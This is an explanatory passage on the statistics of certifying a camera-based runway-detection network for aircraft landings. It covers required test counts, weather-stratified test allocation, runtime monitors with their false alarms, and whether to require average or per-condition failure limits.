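To get a failure rate per flight hour, the safety engineer multiplies the failure rate per approach by the number of approaches per flight and divides by the flight's length in hours. With one approach per two-hour flight, 10⁻⁴ per approach becomes 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is five times the FAA's figure for a major failure on large aeroplanes. This comparison shows why the unit matters, but it doesn't prove an error, because Xwing's airline flew small Cessna Caravans and the hazard analysis was only illustrative.

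The engineer also has to account for the rest of the system:

P(system fails) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model fails) × P(no other guidance, given both)

The second and third factors are conditional because one cause may affect several parts. If fog causes both the network and a monitor that uses the same image to fail, the monitor's average success rate is the wrong number to use.

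### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of approaches and a tester runs n independent approaches. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. Xwing's airline made more than 400 flights a week, which gives an idea of how long such tests would take.

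| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 75 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million | About 1,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | About 144,000 years |

The 95% describes how reliably the test plan rejects inadequate models. A model that fails on exactly 1% of approaches would pass the first plan only one time in 20. Jiang and Yang instead calculate the probability that the model is good enough, which requires an assumption about its quality before the tests. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, ten successes in ten tests give only a 10% probability that the true rate is above 99%. After 200 successes in 200 tests, the probability is 87%.

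A tester can allow for failures if the plan states how many in advance. With one failure allowed, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 tests instead of 299. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit method of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and gives an example with a required accuracy of 90%. A model that gets 94 of 100 cases right doesn't pass at the 5% significance level, but one that gets 188 of 200 right does, although its measured accuracy is the same.

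The choice of formula can matter as much as the number of failures. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerated error in the measured rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε at 1.2 percentage points and δ at 0.1%, this requires 26,393 independent pictures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification of AI, uses the same inequality but acknowledges that it is very conservative. The inequality's one-sided form would require about 1.5 million failure-free tests to show a failure rate below 0.1%, compared with 2,995 from the earlier formula.

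All these numbers assume independent tests. If Xwing's network found the runway in all 3,488 certification pictures, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.09%. But if the network always succeeds or fails on all the pictures from a flight together, the set contains only nine independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 28%. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same flight, the set is equivalent to about 88 independent pictures, and the bound is about 3.3%. Adding flights would therefore lower the bound much more than adding pictures per flight.

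### Below one failure in 10,000

Much lower rates require other evidence because testing for them directly would take a thousand years. One option is to combine parts that fail independently. If the network misses the runway on 1 in 10,000 approaches and the other guidance is unavailable on 1 in 1,000, both happen on 1 in 10 million. Testers can establish the two rates separately with about 33,000 tests instead of 30 million, although the combined confidence drops to about 90%. The parts must not share a cause of failure, so an ILS is a better choice for the other guidance than a second network using the same camera, because an ILS doesn't depend on the runway being visible.

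Proof can also reduce the number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the number needed for a program proven correct except in a region that receives a share w of its inputs. Failures can occur only in that region, so testers need about 3w/10⁻⁹ tests there to show an overall failure rate below 10⁻⁹. If w is 1 in 10,000, 300,000 tests are enough. Such proofs are not yet possible for runway cameras, and engineers would also have to know w accurately, which is hard for rare weather.

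### Three kinds of weather

A test set's mix of conditions can change the measured failure rate even when the model stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both get 90.7% if they weight the accuracies for cats and dogs by the actual ratio of the two animals in Germany.

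The same calculation works for weather. The following figures are invented, and each test is a whole approach.

| Weather | Share of approaches | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | About 40% |
| Haze | 4.5% | 1% | 0.045% | About 19% |
| Fog | 0.5% | 20% | 0.100% | About 42% |
| All | 100% | | 0.24% | |

Fog occurs on one approach in 200 but causes more failures than clear air. A proportional test set of 10,000 approaches would contain only 50 in fog, with about ten failures. A tester could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in fog is below about 32%.

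To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the tester should make the number of tests in each condition proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p))

where W is the condition's share of operation and p its failure rate. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more tests to common conditions and to those with less predictable results. The tester needs rough failure rates from a small trial to apply it, then has to weight the results by W. In the next table, the standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and true overall rates.

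| Allocation of 10,000 tests | Clear | Haze | Fog | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to operation | 9,500 | 450 | 50 | 0.047 percentage points |
| Best for the overall rate | 8,225 | 1,227 | 548 | 0.037 percentage points |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,334 | 0.053 percentage points |

A proportional set would need about 16,500 tests to match the precision of the best allocation. The equal allocation is the least precise because it includes too few tests in clear air, where 95% of approaches take place.

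If a separate requirement allows the model to fail on at most 1% of foggy approaches, the tester needs 299 foggy approaches without a failure, however rare fog is. This model would fail on about 60 of them. Collecting 299 foggy approaches in ordinary service would take about 60,000 flights, or nearly three years at 400 a week, so the applicant would have to plan flights around the weather or rely partly on simulation.

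A model that must meet several separate requirements also has more chances to pass one by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass among the requirements. With ten conditions, each would need 528 test cases without a failure instead of 299.

Whether an applicant needs this correction depends on what happens after a failed test. If approval requires a pass in all ten conditions, a model that is inadequate in any one of them already has at most a 5% chance of approval. But if the applicant may remove the failed conditions from the ODD, any conditions the model passed by luck would stay in it, so the correction is justified.

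### What a monitor adds

A monitor can reduce the number of failures that reach the pilot or autopilot without improving the network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation. The network estimates where known points on the runway appear in the image, along with its uncertainty about each. The system calculates the aircraft position that best fits these points, then works out where the points should appear from that position. If the estimated and calculated points differ too much, the system rejects the network's output.

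Valentin and colleagues explain that the network's own uncertainty isn't enough, because the network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. But their check has only two spare coordinates to expose an error, since four runway corners provide eight and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six. If the network finds the corners of a parallel runway of the same shape, those corners may fit together perfectly and give the wrong position.

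Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the failures in fog but none in other weather. Fog's contribution falls from 0.10% to 0.01%, and the overall failure rate from 0.24% to 0.15%. Clear air now accounts for 63% of the remaining failures, so the next improvement should come from better nominal performance.

The monitor also produces false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1% of approaches in clear air, then in 10,000 approaches it interrupts 95 good landings while preventing 9 failures. Each alarm may make the crew abandon the landing and try again, which carries some risk. If more than about 9% of the alarms led to something as serious as the failures the monitor prevents, it would make the system less safe. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would interrupt about one good landing for each failure it prevents.

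Testers also need network failures to verify that the monitor catches 90% of them. The proportional test set would contain about ten failures in fog. If the monitor caught nine of them, its true rate could still be as low as 61%. The set with 548 foggy approaches would contain about 110 failures, and catching 99 of them would show a rate of at least about 84%. Robustness cases on which the network fails are therefore useful evidence about the monitor.

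### Failures with no known frequency

Each term in the overall failure rate is a condition's share of operation multiplied by its failure rate. An adversarial case has no known share, so its term cannot be calculated. Leaving it out treats its frequency as zero, while counting it as one failed test among 10,000 gives it an arbitrary weight.

Moss and colleagues could add up the probabilities of the failures they found because their program searched over angles and distances with stated probabilities. An applicant can sometimes include an adversarial case in such a sum by finding its physical cause. If an adversarial search shows that the network fails when a shadow crosses the runway threshold, engineers can estimate how often such shadows occur and test the network on more of them. Until they have a failure rate, they can cautiously assume that the network always fails in that condition.

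Other adversarial cases can support claims that don't need a frequency, such as a claim that no failure was found for changes up to a stated size. They can also test the monitor and inform the security assessment. Schweighofer and colleagues require an assessment of possible attacks and defences, followed by tests with current attack programs. An attacker chooses when and where to attack a landing system, so even a record of past attacks would be poor evidence of the future rate.

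Engineers can include out-of-domain cases in the sum if they know how often the aircraft leaves the ODD and how often the monitor misses it. Schweighofer and colleagues require applicants to define such scenarios explicitly and sample test data from each one. Testing on these samples gives a detection rate for each scenario, but the applicant still has to use weather records or flight data to find how often the scenario occurs.

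### Average risk or a minimum in every condition

The best argument for weighting by exposure is that the result reflects how often the system will fail in service. Suppose a developer retrains the network, and its failure rate becomes 0.3% in clear air, 1% in haze and 1% in fog. It now meets a limit of 1% in every condition, so a regulator who looked only at the separate limits would prefer it to the old network. But its overall failure rate has risen from 0.24% to 0.335%, so an airline would have about 40% more failures.

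The best argument for a minimum in every condition is that failures in rare conditions may be much more dangerous. In clear air, a pilot who loses the landing aid can usually see the runway. In fog, the pilot may depend on the aid, and clear weather on most other days doesn't make a 20% failure rate any more acceptable on that approach. The two failures count equally in an overall failure rate unless safety engineers weight them by severity.

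A minimum also protects against wrong or changing exposure figures. If the airline moves to an airport where 5% of approaches are in fog and 90.5% in clear air, the overall failure rate of the original network rises from 0.24% to about 1.1%, even though the network is unchanged and its failure rate in fog is still 20%. A separate limit for fog would have exposed the problem before the move.

Both methods depend on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. A "fog" class with a 20% failure rate could combine thin fog at 5% with dense fog at 80%, in which case neither the weighted rate nor the limit for fog would describe an approach in dense fog. Adding classes requires more tests and makes the exposure figures for each class less certain.

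An applicant can use both methods on the same test results, provided that it sets both criteria before seeing them. The 548 foggy approaches can count for 0.5% in the overall rate and also serve as the evidence for a separate limit in fog.
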